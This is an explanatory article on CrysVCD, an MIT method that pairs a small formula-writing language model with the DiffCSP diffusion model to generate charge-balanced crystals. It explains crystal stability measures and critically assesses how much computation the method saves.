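# CrysVCD, MIT's Method for Designing Stable Crystals with AI

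## Crystal stability and how AI models design crystals

CrysVCD, short for "crystal generator with valence-constrained design", is a method for designing new crystalline materials with artificial intelligence. Nine researchers developed it, seven of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A small language model writes a chemical formula whose electric charges balance, and a second model builds a crystal with that formula. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) posted their preprint, *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, on 26 July 2025. The journal *Nature Computational Science* published the work on 26 August 2026, and MIT News announced it the same day in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*.

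Mouyang Cheng and Hao Tang, both materials scientists, and Weiliang Luo, a chemist, contributed equally to the preprint. Their co-authors at MIT are Bowen Yu, a physics undergraduate, and the professors Ju Li, Heather Kulik and Mingda Li. Yongqiang Cheng works at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Weiwei Xie at Michigan State University. The authors declare a patent application related to the work.

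CrysVCD addresses the gap between how quickly AI models can propose crystals and how long it takes to check them. Generative models, which produce new examples resembling the data they learned from, can propose millions of candidate crystals. According to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), proposed inorganic crystals now outnumber those chemists have synthesized by more than ten to one. Many candidates would fall apart or turn into something else, and finding out which ones takes long calculations. Mouyang Cheng, who helped develop the method, told MIT News that validation, especially stability testing, takes something like 90 percent of the computation needed to create usable materials and can last weeks or months. This is his estimate, and the announcement gives no measurement to support it. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, a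 benchmark for crystal generators, also describe the computation needed to generate crystals as typically negligible compared with that needed to validate them. A generator that produces fewer unstable candidates would therefore reduce the computing time spent on validation.

### Atoms, lattice and charge

A crystal is a solid in which a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in all three directions. A complete description of a crystal specifies its atom types, their positions and the lattice, which *Generative AI for crystal structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025) abbreviates as (A, X, L). A lists the element at each site. X gives the positions, often as fractions of the cell's edges, so that (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is the centre of the cell. L gives the shape of the cell through three edge lengths and three angles. This information is enough to reconstruct the crystal, so an AI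 model can design a crystal by generating it.

A compound's formula gives only the proportions of its elements. Chemists judge whether those proportions are plausible using oxidation states, also called valences. An atom's oxidation state is the charge it would have if shared electrons belonged wholly to one of the atoms sharing them. The real charge is usually smaller. In zirconium dioxide, ZrO2, zirconium has the oxidation state +4 and each oxygen −2. The sum is 4 + 2 × (−2) = 0, so the formula has charge balance. With the same oxidation states, ZrO would have a net charge of +2, so it would fail this test. In general, if a formula contains cᵢ atoms with oxidation state vᵢ, charge balance requires Σ cᵢvᵢ = 0. Many elements have more than one possible oxidation state (manganese ranges from +2 to +7), so a check may have to try several combinations before it finds one that balances.

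Charge balance takes little computation to test, but it is a fairly coarse filter. Betala and colleagues note that some crystals already observed in experiments fail such tests, for example because of partial oxidation, which is hard to quantify. According to De Breuck and colleagues, successful generators often produce more than 90 percent "valid" crystals, meaning crystals with balanced charges, reasonable distances between atoms and consistent symmetry. Crystals that meet these criteria can still be unstable.

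### Energy above hull

A crystal is thermodynamically stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by regrouping into other phases. A phase is a distinct solid with its own composition and structure. Researchers measure this stability with the energy above hull, which is how much more energy per atom a crystal has than the most stable known combination of phases with the same overall composition.

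An example with two invented elements, A and B, shows how the calculation works. Energies are measured per atom relative to the pure elements, so A and B are each at zero. The only known compound, AB, is at −0.40 electronvolts (eV, the usual unit of energy at the scale of atoms) per atom. On a plot of energy against the share of B, one straight line runs from pure A to AB and another from AB to pure B. Together the lines form the convex hull. A point on either line represents a mixture of the two phases at its ends.

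A model proposes a crystal A3B with an energy of −0.15 eV per atom. The negative value means the crystal has less energy than separate lumps of A and B. But A3B is one quarter B, and at that composition the line between A and AB is at −0.20 eV per atom, so the candidate lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. Counting atoms gives the same result. The four atoms of A3B have a total energy of 4 × (−0.15) = −0.60 eV, while the same atoms regrouped as two of A and one unit of AB have −0.80 eV, which is 0.20 eV less, or 0.05 eV per atom. If the candidate's energy were −0.25 eV per atom, it would lie below the old line, and the hull would bend down to pass through it.

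A crystal's calculated stability can change when someone finds another compound of the same elements. Suppose someone later finds a compound A2B at −0.36 eV per atom. The hull at one quarter B drops to −0.27 eV per atom, and A3B now lies 0.12 eV per atom above it. Metni, Ruple and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* that known hulls are often incomplete, particularly for systems with many elements, so some crystals look stable when they are not.

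Researchers usually count a crystal as stable if its energy above hull is zero or less. Many also accept values up to about 0.1 eV per atom, a range often called metastable. A crystal in this range would release energy by decomposing, but may do so too slowly to matter. *Pivotal Role of Surface Terminations in MXene Thermodynamic Stability* gives the example of Zr3C2O2, a layered material that could split into zirconium carbide and zirconium dioxide but would probably do so very slowly.

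Data on real materials support allowing some energy above the hull. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues found about half of the experimentally reported materials in a large crystal database on the hull, and 90 percent of the others within 0.067 eV per atom of it. A cutoff of 0.1 eV per atom admits nearly all known solids, but also a great many structures nobody has made. Metni and colleagues add that the right threshold varies with the chemistry and that experimental groups often use a stricter one, so a stability percentage means little unless its cutoff is given.

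### Phonon stability

The hull is used to compare a crystal's energy with that of competing phases. Phonon stability, also called dynamical or lattice-dynamics stability, means that the crystal's atoms return to their places after a small nudge.

Atoms in a crystal vibrate all the time, and physicists break the motion down into collective patterns called phonon modes, each with its own frequency. A cell of 20 atoms has 60 modes for every wavelength and direction. If Q is the size of a displacement along one mode and ω its frequency, the energy changes by

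U(Q) = ½ω²Q²

as Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues (2022), in *The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals*, explain. This holds for small displacements, where the atoms behave as if springs connected them.

The crystal is like a ball on a landscape whose height is the energy. If ω² is positive, the ball sits at the bottom of a valley and rolls back when pushed. If ω² is negative, it sits on a ridge, and the slightest sideways push sends it down. The frequency ω is then the square root of a negative number, which is why it is called an "imaginary frequency". The atoms don't vibrate in such a mode, because the force drives them further along the pattern instead of pulling them back, so the crystal would distort spontaneously. A single imaginary mode is enough to make a crystal fail, however many of its other modes are real, just as a ball on a ridge can be stable along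 the ridge and still fall off sideways.

Some imaginary frequencies are calculation errors. In a compound of bismuth, tin and oxygen that Pallikara and colleagues discuss, one imaginary mode appeared because the simulated block of crystal was too small to hold a whole wavelength of the vibration. It disappeared when the researchers doubled the block in that direction. Other imaginary frequencies are genuine, but the material exists anyway. Lead titanate has a cubic form above 763 kelvin, although the standard calculation, which leaves out heat, gives it an imaginary mode. At high temperature the atoms can move among several similar low-energy arrangements, and the cubic structure is their average. A failed phonon test is therefore good evidence that a crystal is unstable at low temperature, but weaker evidence that a high-temperature phase is unstable.

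A crystal can pass either test and fail the other. Betala and colleagues point out that a structure within 0.1 eV of the hull may still sit on an energy ridge, where a small shift of its atoms can lower its energy. Diamond is a familiar example of the opposite case. At ordinary pressure it has slightly more energy than graphite, but it remains diamond because it sits in its own energy valley.

### Mechanical stability and synthesis

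Mechanical, or elastic, stability is narrower than phonon stability. A crystal is mechanically stable if it resists uniform stretching, squeezing and shearing of the whole lattice. Such a crystal can still have an unstable vibration in which atoms inside the cell shift against one another. MIT News uses "mechanical stability" for a CrysVCD result that Cheng and colleagues obtained from phonon calculations.

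Stability alone does not determine whether chemists can make a material. Synthesis also depends on kinetics, meaning the speed and route of the reactions, and on conditions such as temperature. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026), a paper on the uses of chemical bonding concepts, describes energy above hull as a purely thermodynamic measure that gives little information about kinetics and often leaves out temperature effects. According to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, in August 2025 the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, listed 21 different structures of silica (SiO2) within 0.01 eV of the hull. Energy above hull gives a chemist almost no reason to try one of them before another. The same paper describes a further screening step that uses models to predict how easily a crystal can be synthesized. This step reduced more than 4.4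 million simulated structures to 24 promising ones.

### Quantum calculations and machine-learned potentials

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum calculation of a material's energy and properties. It works with the overall electron density, which is far easier than following every electron separately. A researcher supplies a complete arrangement of atoms, and the program shifts them until the forces nearly vanish (a step called relaxation) and calculates the energy. The computing time grows quickly with the number of atoms. Phonon calculations take even longer, since a common method displaces atoms slightly in a block of many unit cells and recalculates the forces each time. De Breuck and colleagues report that researchers run phonon checks with DFT only in select cases.

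A machine-learned potential is a neural network trained on DFT results to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one. It is much faster than DFT but less accurate, and it tends to reproduce the biases of its training data. CrysVCD uses a potential called MatterSim for both stability tests. Energies from a potential and from DFT may differ systematically. Betala and colleagues found that comparing a potential's energies with a hull calculated with DFT can make stability predictions less accurate, so they calculate the candidate and the hull with the same potential, and average over three potentials.

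### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a crystal structure by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a known crystal until no trace of the structure is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in the noisy versions. To generate a crystal, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts the noise that the network predicts, typically about 1,000 times according to Cheng and colleagues. Because the network was trained on many real crystals, the result tends to resemble one. The procedure itself does not require balanced charges or low energy, so the model learns these patterns only to the extent that the training examples contain them.

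Some diffusion models, such as Microsoft's MatterGen, generate the atom types, positions and lattice together. Others start from a given formula and generate only the arrangement of the atoms. This smaller task is called crystal structure prediction, and CrysVCD's second stage performs it. Before generative models, researchers tried many arrangements, calculated the energy of each with DFT and kept those with the lowest energy.

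Many of these models learn from MP-20, a set of crystals from the Materials Project with at most 20 atoms in the unit cell. Metni and colleagues put its size at about 45,000 crystals. Every crystal in the set has an energy above hull of less than 0.1 eV per atom, so it includes no clearly unstable examples. Developers often then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set, such as crystals with a desired property. This takes much less data and computing than training a new model from scratch.

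### The stable, unique and novel rate

Energy alone is a poor measure of a generator, because a model could score perfectly by repeatedly producing a known stable crystal such as table salt. Researchers therefore often report the stable, unique and novel rate, which is the share of generated crystals that are stable, do not repeat one another and are absent from a reference database. Studies differ in the stability threshold they use and in the software settings that determine when two structures count as the same. The rate also depends on the database, since fewer crystals count as novel when the database is larger. De Breuck and colleagues note that uniqueness and novelty usually fall as a model generates more crystals.

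Betala and colleagues tried to remove these differences by testing 12 generators, all trained on MP-20, under identical rules. They took 2,500 crystals from nearly every model and compared them with a reference of about five million structures. With a threshold of zero, no more than 1 percent of any model's crystals were stable, unique and novel. The highest rate of unique and novel crystals between zero and 0.1 eV above the hull was 15.8 percent.

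These rates are low partly because the threshold is strict. When the same researchers scored a sample of crystals that the Materials Project marks as experimentally known, only 2.2 percent counted as stable and another 63.2 percent as metastable. They also scored all crystals without relaxing them again, which they say probably lowers the rates. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

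One of their baselines used no generative model. A program filled known crystal patterns at random with charge-balanced formulas and kept the crystals that a machine-learned potential predicted to be within 0.1 eV of the hull. Of these, 14.1 percent were metastable, unique and novel, close to the 15.8 percent achieved by the best of the 12 models. The energy filter accounts for part of this result, so the contribution of balanced charges alone is unclear. Still, the baseline sets a high standard for any generator that also starts from a charge-balanced formula.

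## Writing a charge-balanced formula first

CrysVCD splits the design of a crystal into two tasks: choosing a formula and arranging its atoms. The split relies on a basic identity of probability. Any generator of complete crystals has some probability p(A, X, L) of producing a given combination of atom types A, positions X and lattice L, and this probability is the product of two factors:

p(A, X, L) = p(A) × p(X, L | A)

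Here p(A) is the probability of the atom types alone, and p(X, L | A) is the probability of the positions and lattice given those atom types. If a generator produces zirconium dioxide in 2 percent of its runs and a quarter of those crystals have the cubic structure, it produces cubic zirconium dioxide in 0.5 percent of its runs.

Diffusion models that generate everything together don't use this identity. The atom types can change during the run, so a program can check the charges only at the end. Cheng and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each factor. The formula is completed first and stays fixed during diffusion, so a program can test it, and discard it if necessary, before that compute-intensive step starts.

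Because the identity is exact, two perfect models would together produce the same crystals as one perfect joint model. With imperfect models, the split has a disadvantage because the formula model has to generate a composition without any information about the structure. A joint generator can replace an atom that doesn't fit its surroundings partway through a run, but CrysVCD's second stage has to build a structure from whatever formula it receives, even if no arrangement of those atoms is stable.

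### Labelling the training data

MP-20 records the atoms and their positions in each crystal but not their oxidation states, so Cheng and colleagues wrote an algorithm to add them. They first excluded the noble gases, the lanthanides (the metals from lanthanum to lutetium), the actinides (the row that includes uranium) and other radioactive elements. For each remaining element, they listed by hand the nonzero oxidation states common in ionic compounds, and they added zero for elements that typically appear in alloys.

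The algorithm classifies each material as an alloy or an ionic compound. If every element in the material may have an oxidation state of zero, it is treated as an alloy and all its atoms are assigned zero. Otherwise, it is treated as an ionic compound, and the algorithm looks for nonzero oxidation states that add up to zero. It uses a breadth-first search, which extends all the partial assignments by one choice at a time instead of following a single one to the end.

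Magnetite, Fe3O4, shows why the search has to consider atoms of the same element separately. If each oxygen has −2, the four of them contribute −8, so the three iron atoms must contribute +8. No whole number works for all three, since 8 divided by 3 is about 2.67. Iron is common as both +2 and +3, however, and the possible totals for three atoms are +6, +7, +8 and +9. One atom at +2 and two at +3 give the right total:

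1(+2) + 2(+3) + 4(−2) = 0

Magnetite contains iron in two oxidation states, which chemists call mixed valence. A simpler test that allows only one oxidation state per element would reject magnetite, even though it is one of the world's main iron ores.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of atoms, and a cell can have up to 20, so the algorithm abandons branches that plausible valences could never balance. In magnetite, for instance, the iron atoms contribute at least +6, so the algorithm abandons any assignment that gives the four oxygen atoms a total of only −4.

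Two further rules remove assignments whose charges balance but that make little chemical sense. One concerns comproportionation, a reaction in which atoms of the same element in high and low oxidation states end up in a state in between. If an element's list contains three states, the lowest and highest may not occur together in one compound. Manganese can be +2, +3 or +4, so the algorithm does not combine Mn2+ with Mn4+. Lead is commonly +2 or +4 but not +3. As long as its list has no +3, the rule permits red lead, Pb3O4, which balances as 2(+2) + 1(+4) + 4(−2) = 0.

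The other rule forbids one element from having both positive and negative oxidation states in the same material. Ammonium nitrate, NH4NO3, breaks it. Nitrogen has −3 in the ammonium group and +5 in the nitrate group, and with hydrogen at +1 and oxygen at −2 the sum is

1(−3) + 1(+5) + 4(+1) + 3(−2) = 0

Ammonium nitrate is a real compound, and its charges balance with one nitrogen atom at −3 and the other at +5, but the algorithm may not use this assignment. If hydrogen and oxygen keep their usual values, the only alternative that gives both nitrogen atoms the same sign is +1 for each. The compound would then be mislabeled if +1 is on the list for nitrogen, or dropped from the training data if it isn't.

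Such cases seem to be rare in MP-20. To train a diffusion model, John, Jelfs and colleagues (2026), in *OxiGen*, used a neural network to label the oxidation states in the same dataset. They discarded structures where the predicted labels gave an element both positive and negative states, or more than two states, and this removed only 253 of the 27,136 training structures. However, MP-20 is a favourable dataset for the rule because it contains few of the molecular groups found in compounds like ammonium nitrate.

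Cheng and colleagues discarded every material for which their search failed. The training split of their labelled dataset, MP-20-valence, contains 15,790 entries, of which 8,299 are alloys and 7,491 are ionic compounds.

### A small language model for formulas

The formula model has the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In CrysVCD, a token is an element with an oxidation state, such as Fe3+, and each token comes with a count of atoms. The vocabulary has 217 such element tokens and two markers for the start and end of a formula. Counts run from 0 to 20, with 0 for the markers.

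Zirconium dioxide becomes a short sequence: the start marker, Zr4+ with the count 1, O2− with the count 2, and the end marker. The counts refer to atoms in the unit cell, so the model chooses the size of the cell as well as the proportions. The most common natural form of zirconium dioxide has 12 atoms in its cell, which corresponds to counts of 4 and 8. The probability of a whole formula is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which depends on everything before it:

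p(A) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …

where each a is one token with its count. After Zr4+, for example, a well-trained model should give a high probability to O2− with twice the count.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ordinary language models start with random numbers and adjust them during training, which works well with billions of words of text. Cheng and colleagues had fewer than 16,000 formulas, so they gave the model some chemistry in advance. Each embedding is the sum of three lists of 128 numbers. The model learns one list for each token and another for each count, and calculates the third from a table of electron configurations, which contains the atomic number, the number of electrons in each orbital and the number in the outer shell.

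The table encodes chemical similarities from the start. Oxide (O2−) and sulfide (S2−) ions both have eight outer electrons, so part of their description is identical, and some of what the model learns about oxides can carry over to sulfides. Two oxidation states of one element share an atomic number but have different numbers of electrons, such as 23 for Mn2+ and 18 for Mn7+.

The language model has three layers, each with four attention heads, the components that relate the tokens of a sequence to one another. By a standard estimate, it has roughly 600,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers reduced its size to save computing time and to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning general patterns. They also added up to three random reorderings of each formula to the training data, because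 the order of the elements has no chemical meaning.

Cheng and colleagues trained one such model on the alloys and another on the ionic compounds. To steer either model towards a property such as high thermal conductivity, they turn the desired value into a list of 128 numbers and add it to the embedding of the start marker. Every later prediction depends on that marker, so the target can influence the whole formula.

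### The filter, and the exemption for alloys

At each step, the ionic model produces 219 scores for the next token and 21 for the count. It learns which combinations go together only from examples, and nothing in it forces the charges to balance, so it can produce a formula such as one Fe3+ followed by two O2−, which has a total charge of −1. The researchers therefore added a filter that passes only balanced formulas to the diffusion model. Every token already includes an oxidation state, so the filter can simply add up the charges without having to search for an assignment of oxidation states.

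In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe the generated crystals as balanced "by construction". For ionic compounds, "by rejection" would be more accurate, because the model can propose any formula and a separate program removes those that do not balance. The finished formulas are balanced either way, so the distinction matters mainly when comparing CrysVCD with OxiGen, which applies the constraint during diffusion.

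Alloys need no filter. Every atom in an alloy counts as having zero charge, so any combination of the allowed elements, in any proportions, is balanced. The valence constraint in CrysVCD's name therefore has no effect on 53 percent of the training entries (8,299 of 15,790).

Exempting metals is normal practice. In a pure metal or an alloy, the outer electrons move through the whole crystal, so assigning them to particular atoms makes little sense. In their benchmark, Betala and colleagues also give every atom in an all-metal structure an oxidation state of zero and count the structure as balanced. John and colleagues do the same.

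However, CrysVCD's alloy class is broader than this and, according to the preprint's supplement, also includes nonmetals such as hydrogen, boron and carbon. A compound of magnesium and hydrogen can therefore count as an alloy, although chemists usually describe magnesium hydride, MgH2, as Mg2+ with two H−. If the alloy model proposed MgH3, no filter would reject it. Such compounds appear to be fairly numerous. John and colleagues found 7,926 all-metal structures in the full MP-20 training set, whereas Cheng and colleagues have 8,299 alloys in a much smaller set that excludes all lanthanides and actinides.

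### Five steps and 1,000 steps

In MIT News, two of the developers describe the method's speed. Weiliang Luo describes ordinary diffusion as taking "1,000 steps to create one material", and Hao Tang says of CrysVCD that "you can think of it like five steps". Those five steps produce only the formula, though the two remarks together could suggest that they produce a whole crystal.

The formula model takes one step for each element-valence pair and one for the end marker, so a compound with three pairs takes four steps and a compound with four pairs takes five. Three-element compounds are the most common in MP-20. After the filter accepts a formula, the diffusion model still runs in full, typically for 1,000 steps. A finished crystal therefore takes about 1,005 steps, slightly more than it would without the formula model.

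Each step of the formula stage runs a very small network on at most a dozen tokens, while each step of the structure stage runs a larger network on every atom in the cell and its neighbours. Cheng and colleagues timed both stages by generating formulas one at a time until they had 100 different ones, then building one structure for each. They concluded that the formula stage does not significantly increase the computing time. The test is good evidence for this, but it didn't measure how much computing the stage saves.

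### How much diffusion the filter saves

Any saving has to come from diffusion runs that never take place. Suppose a generator produces crystals without regard to charge, and a share v of them turn out to balance. A researcher who checks the charges afterwards needs on average 1/v runs for each balanced crystal, just as someone who needs a six from a fair die needs six throws on average. With the formula chosen first, one run is enough. If D is the cost of a diffusion run, F the cost of generating one formula and w the share of formulas that pass the filter, the two costs per balanced crystal are

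check afterwards: D / v

check first: D + F / w

F is so small that the second total is close to D even if the formula model is often wrong. If half of its formulas failed, it would need about ten short steps instead of five, in addition to the 1,000 long ones. Computation therefore falls by a factor of about 1/v, which depends on how often existing generators already balance the charges.

Crystal generators usually produce charge-balanced formulas. In *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 formulas from each of six generators with SMACT, a program that searches for balanced oxidation states. Between 93 and 97 percent passed, including 93.1 percent of those from DiffCSP, the diffusion model that CrysVCD uses in its second stage.

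These numbers come from a lenient test, since SMACT counted alloys as balanced. John and colleagues left alloys out and used a stricter version, which allows only one oxidation state per element and requires the more electron-attracting elements to have the more negative states. They also retrained all the generators on their own version of MP-20. With these changes, DiffCSP reached 78.5 percent and MatterGen 81.2 percent. The table also includes the strictest test by Mastej and colleagues, which allows an oxidation state only if it accounts for at least half of that element's recorded occurrences.

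| Test | Generator | Share that passes (v) | Diffusion runs per passing crystal (1/v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible oxidation state, alloys pass (Mastej and colleagues) | DiffCSP | 93.1% | 1.07 |
| Any feasible oxidation state, alloys pass (Mastej and colleagues) | MatterGen | 95.0% | 1.05 |
| Stricter test, alloys left out (John and colleagues) | DiffCSP | 78.5% | 1.27 |
| Stricter test, alloys left out (John and colleagues) | MatterGen | 81.2% | 1.23 |
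| Dominant oxidation states only, alloys pass (Mastej and colleagues) | DiffCSP | 48.9% | 2.04 |
| Dominant oxidation states only, alloys pass (Mastej and colleagues) | MatterGen | 47.7% | 2.10 |

Choosing the formula first saves 5 to 22 percent of the diffusion runs when the crystals need only ordinary charge balance, and still only about half when they must have the most common oxidation states. A tenfold saving would require a generator that balances the charges in only one crystal out of ten.

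That can happen when researchers aim for an unusual property. John and colleagues fine-tuned MatterGen to produce crystals with a chosen band gap, the energy an electron needs to carry current. As they raised the target from 1 to 7 electronvolts, where MP-20 has few examples, the share of balanced formulas fell sharply. A formula filter is more useful in such a search than in general-purpose generation. CrysVCD's searches for heat conductors and dielectrics are of this type.

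In the preprint's abstract, Cheng and colleagues claim "orders-of-magnitude more efficient chemical valence checking" than with screening after generation. This is correct in a narrow sense, since finding out whether a candidate's charges balance takes about five steps with CrysVCD and about 1,000 with a joint generator. But when more than nine candidates in ten would have passed anyway, finding out early saves little computation. The check itself takes little time with either method. On a single processor core, SMACT needed about 15 milliseconds per formula, or less than three minutes for 10,000.

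Only the MIT News announcement makes the broader claim that the approach created stable materials "an order of magnitude more efficiently" than screening after generation. Removing unbalanced formulas could not by itself produce such a gain over DiffCSP or MatterGen. In the best case for the filter, no unbalanced crystal is ever stable. If a share s of the balanced crystals is stable, the stable share of all crystals is v × s, and the filter raises it to s. The improvement is again a factor of 1/v, at most about 1.3 for the ordinary tests in the table. A tenfold gain would need another source, perhaps the fine-tuning on stability labels or a comparison with a generator that produces balanced crystals far less often.

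The real effect of the filter is probably smaller than this best case. Mastej and colleagues used a machine-learned potential to calculate the energy above hull of more than 58,000 generated crystals. The medians for balanced and unbalanced crystals differed by only 0.011 eV per atom, or 0.089 when they allowed only the dominant oxidation states. Under that stricter rule, 62 percent of the crystals that passed were metastable (within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull), compared with 35 percent of those that failed. About half of all crystals passed, so keeping only those would raise the metastable share from roughly 48 to 62 percent.

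The same researchers tested the effect of charge balance separately from that of using common oxidation states. They further trained an existing diffusion model, Chemeleon2, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. When the reward depended only on whether a formula passed SMACT's test, the share of metastable crystals barely rose, from 32.8 to 33.0 percent. When the reward also depended on how common the oxidation states were, the share rose to 43.1 percent, although fewer of the crystals were novel. Cheng and colleagues built their list from commonly observed states, so CrysVCD may benefit more from that choice than from the requirement that charges add up to zero.

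Diffusion accounts for only a small part of the total computation. If Mouyang Cheng's estimate is right and validation takes 90 percent, a researcher who already checks charges before validation would save about 2 percent of the total by generating the formula first, even with the less favourable figure for DiffCSP. Someone who validates every crystal without checking charges would save more, up to about 22 percent, but could get nearly all of that saving by checking charges with SMACT.

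The two-stage design also lets a researcher discard formulas that are duplicates, describe known compounds or contain expensive elements before building any structures. Because the stages are separate, the second can use any crystal structure prediction method, including older search methods that use no neural network. MIT News reports that CrysVCD helped several commonly used models satisfy the valence rules more often, but in the preprint the researchers combined it only with DiffCSP.

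### How well charge balance marks out real compounds

Cheng and colleagues report that their labelling covers 97.6 percent of the materials in MP-20 "within the remaining chemical space", meaning the materials left after they excluded certain elements. The labelled set has 15,790 of MP-20's 27,136 training structures, or 58 percent. If the 97.6 percent coverage also holds for the training structures, about 16,200 of them contained only allowed elements, and nearly 11,000, around 40 percent of the total, were removed because they contained an excluded element. The excluded elements include the lanthanides, so CrysVCD in its present form cannot propose the many magnet, laser and phosphor materials that contain them.

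The 97.6 percent also includes the alloys, which cannot fail. By the same arithmetic, about 390 compounds failed, all of them ionic, so the search balanced about 95 percent of the ionic compounds it tried. John and colleagues got almost the same result with a different list of oxidation states. They could not balance 1,003 of roughly 18,900 training structures that were neither alloys nor pure elements, a failure rate of 5.3 percent.

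These figures are well above the 37 percent of synthesized inorganic materials that balance when each element must have one of its common oxidation states. Among compounds of caesium with one other element, only 23 percent balance, although caesium gives up an electron more readily than almost any other element and should suit the rule well. Taken at face value, these percentages mean that a filter based on common oxidation states would discard most known inorganic materials.

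Much of the gap comes from how strict the test is. Mastej and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of MP-20 structures pass if any feasible oxidation state is allowed, but 59.7 percent pass if only the dominant ones are. The lower figure still includes alloys, which pass automatically and make up about 29 percent of MP-20 by John and colleagues' count. Without alloys, no more than about 43 percent of the remaining structures pass, which is close to the 37 percent for synthesized materials in general.

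CrysVCD avoids part of this problem in two ways. It allows mixed valence, so it keeps compounds such as magnetite and red lead, which a test with one oxidation state per element rejects. It also has an alloy class, which keeps metallic materials that fail an ordinary charge test because metals nearly always have positive oxidation states, with no negative ones to cancel them. Allowing mixed valence improves the rule, because the charges still have to balance. The alloy class suspends the rule, so whether a proposed alloy is plausible depends entirely on what the model has learned from its examples.

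This approach still cannot produce some ionic compounds. Caesium superoxide, CsO2, is a known solid in which two oxygen atoms share one negative charge, so each has a charge of −½. Because caesium is +1, the two oxygen charges must add up to −1, which is impossible if both are negative whole numbers. John and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, since whole-number oxidation states become ambiguous when atoms share electrons strongly or when the charge spreads over several atoms. High pressure produces further exceptions, such as NaCl3, which researchers have made although it violates the usual charges of sodium and chlorine.

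The charge-balance rule separates real compounds from random formulas quite well. In a test that mixed 2,410 synthesized materials with 48,199 artificial ones, formulas that balanced were between four and five times as likely to be real as formulas picked at random. But the artificial formulas had random counts between 1 and 20 for each element, so they seldom balanced. Crystal generators are trained on real compounds and rarely produce unbalanced formulas, so the rule removes much less of their output.

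Mastej and colleagues point out that CrysVCD's fixed list of oxidation states also applies the same strictness to every search. They prefer an adjustable threshold, which would let users require common states when they want a material that is easy to make and allow rare ones when they are looking for unusual chemistry. Their full table contains 490 combinations of element and oxidation state, while CrysVCD has 217 tokens for a smaller set of elements, including some zero oxidation states for alloys. The level of strictness matters more for newer materials, because 84 percent of compounds first made in the 1920s balance with common oxidation states, but only 38 percent of those from the 2010s do. Alloys and mixed-valence compounds, which CrysVCD can handle, may account for some of the decline. To generate the other compounds that don't balance, CrysVCD's developers would have to extend the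 list or relax the rule.

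## Building the structure and testing its stability

Once a formula passes the filter, DiffCSP arranges its atoms into a crystal. *Crystal Structure Prediction by Joint Equivariant Diffusion* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model. Cheng and colleagues kept its standard settings and trained a single model for both alloys and ionic compounds. They then fine-tuned it on stable and unstable crystals it had generated.

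### How DiffCSP arranges the atoms

DiffCSP receives a list of atoms, such as four zirconium and eight oxygen atoms. It generates the lattice as three three-dimensional vectors and the position of every atom in fractional coordinates. Cheng and colleagues describe its input as atom types and counts, so it seems not to use the oxidation states. For magnetite, it would receive three iron atoms with no label distinguishing Fe2+ from Fe3+.

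During training, the program adds noise to the lattice and to the positions in different ways. For the lattice, it uses

L_t = √ᾱ_t × L₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

where L₀ is the real lattice, ε is a set of random numbers from a bell curve, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. By the last step almost nothing of L₀ remains.

Positions need another rule because the cell repeats. Fractional coordinates of 0.98 and 0.02 look far apart, but an atom leaving one side of the cell re-enters on the other, so the real distance is only 0.04. The program therefore uses

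F_t = w(F₀ + σ_t × ε)

where F₀ contains the real positions, σ_t sets the amount of noise, and w removes the whole-number part of each coordinate. An atom at 0.95 that moves by 0.10 ends up at 0.05. When σ_t is large, an atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell.

To generate a structure, the program runs this process in reverse, starting with a random lattice drawn from the bell curve and each atom at a random point. At every step, a neural network uses the current lattice, positions, atom types and step number to predict the noise in the lattice and a direction of movement for each atom. The program adjusts the lattice and positions slightly and repeats, so the cell can change shape while the atoms settle into it.

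Rotating a crystal, shifting all its atoms by the same amount or listing them in another order doesn't change its structure. Jiao and colleagues built these symmetries into the network so that it doesn't have to learn them from examples. Each atom has a list of numbers, which the network updates using information from every other atom in the cell. For each pair of atoms, the network uses the lengths of the lattice vectors and the angles between them, which stay the same when the crystal rotates. It also uses sines and cosines of the difference in the atoms' positions, which repeat from one cell to the next.

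Jiao and colleagues tested the model by giving it the formulas of MP-20 crystals that they had kept out of the training data and counting how often it reproduced the known structures. They also tested versions of the model with one feature changed.

| Version of DiffCSP | Known structures matched in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Full model | 51.5% |
| Lattice first, then positions | 50.0% |
| Positions first, then lattice | 36.7% |
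| Ordinary noise for positions, without wrapping | 34.1% |
| Plain differences in position, without sines and cosines | 29.2% |
| Lattice without the rotation symmetry | 1.7% |

When DiffCSP made 20 attempts per formula, at least one matched the known structure for 77.9 percent of the crystals. The researchers also compared DiffCSP with USPEX, a program that searches for structures with an evolutionary algorithm and DFT. Given 20 candidates for each of 15 compounds, DiffCSP found 11 of the known structures and USPEX found 8. DiffCSP took an average of 10 seconds per compound, and USPEX took 12.5 hours.

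A single attempt therefore misses the known structure about half the time, even for formulas that have a stable or nearly stable one. The structure it produces instead may still be stable, since many compounds have more than one form. But CrysVCD probably fails on some good formulas because it arranges the atoms badly, and building several structures per formula might fix some of these failures.

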